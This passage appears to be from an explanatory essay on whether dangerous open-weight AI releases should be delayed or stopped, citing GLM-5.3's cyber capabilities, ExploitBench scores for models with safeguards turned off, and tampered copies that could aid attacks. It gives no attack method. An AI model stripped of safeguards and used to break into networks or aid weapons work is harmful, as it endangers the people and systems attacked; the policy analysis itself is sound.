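Companies can meet some of these needs by giving selected people access to closed models without the usual restrictions, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. That helps a large software company more than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program and has never heard of the scheme. It also lets the AI company decide who counts as a defender. A public body could instead select the users and handle emergencies, so that the victim of a break-in would not have to wait for a competitor's permission. Research on a model's internals is harder to accommodate, but a government laboratory could let visiting researchers study the weights on secure machines.

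### The case for stopping the most dangerous releases

The main argument for stopping some releases is that publication is irreversible, which can be true even if open models aren't generally harmful. A company can keep a model private and publish it later if it turns out to be safe, but it can't take back a dangerous model it has already published. UK AISI describes the open release of models with dangerous capabilities as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

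An example with invented numbers shows when it is worth delaying a release for tests. Suppose a release has a 5 per cent chance of eventually causing $100 billion of damage, and three months of tests would reveal the danger in half of such cases. Waiting then prevents $2.5 billion of damage on average, so it is the better choice if three months of earlier access would be worth less than that to the public. If the chance of disaster is only one in 1,000, waiting prevents an average of $50 million of damage, and immediate release may well be better.

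Waiting prevents much less damage if another developer is about to publish an equally dangerous model. So the argument is strongest for a model clearly ahead of every open alternative, and its supporters need other countries to cooperate.

They disagree with their opponents about how close current models are to that point. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards have significantly increased what malicious actors can do. Brockman, Fasano and Fasano's colleagues work for companies that compete with Z.ai, and OpenAI had recently let its own models break into Hugging Face.

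*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that earlier tests of Kimi K3 were less alarming. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. GLM-5.3 has since scored considerably higher than Kimi K3 on the benchmark. Cornelißen adds that anyone who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. But a hosted provider can refuse to help and ban the account.

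Few of the companies involved want to ban open weights. Anthropic, which has published some of the sharpest warnings about GLM-5.3, joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A narrower rule might stop a release only if a tampered copy of the model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, or could attack well-defended networks without human guidance. It would leave most open-weight models alone, but it would need an authority that can test a model thoroughly before release and block it.
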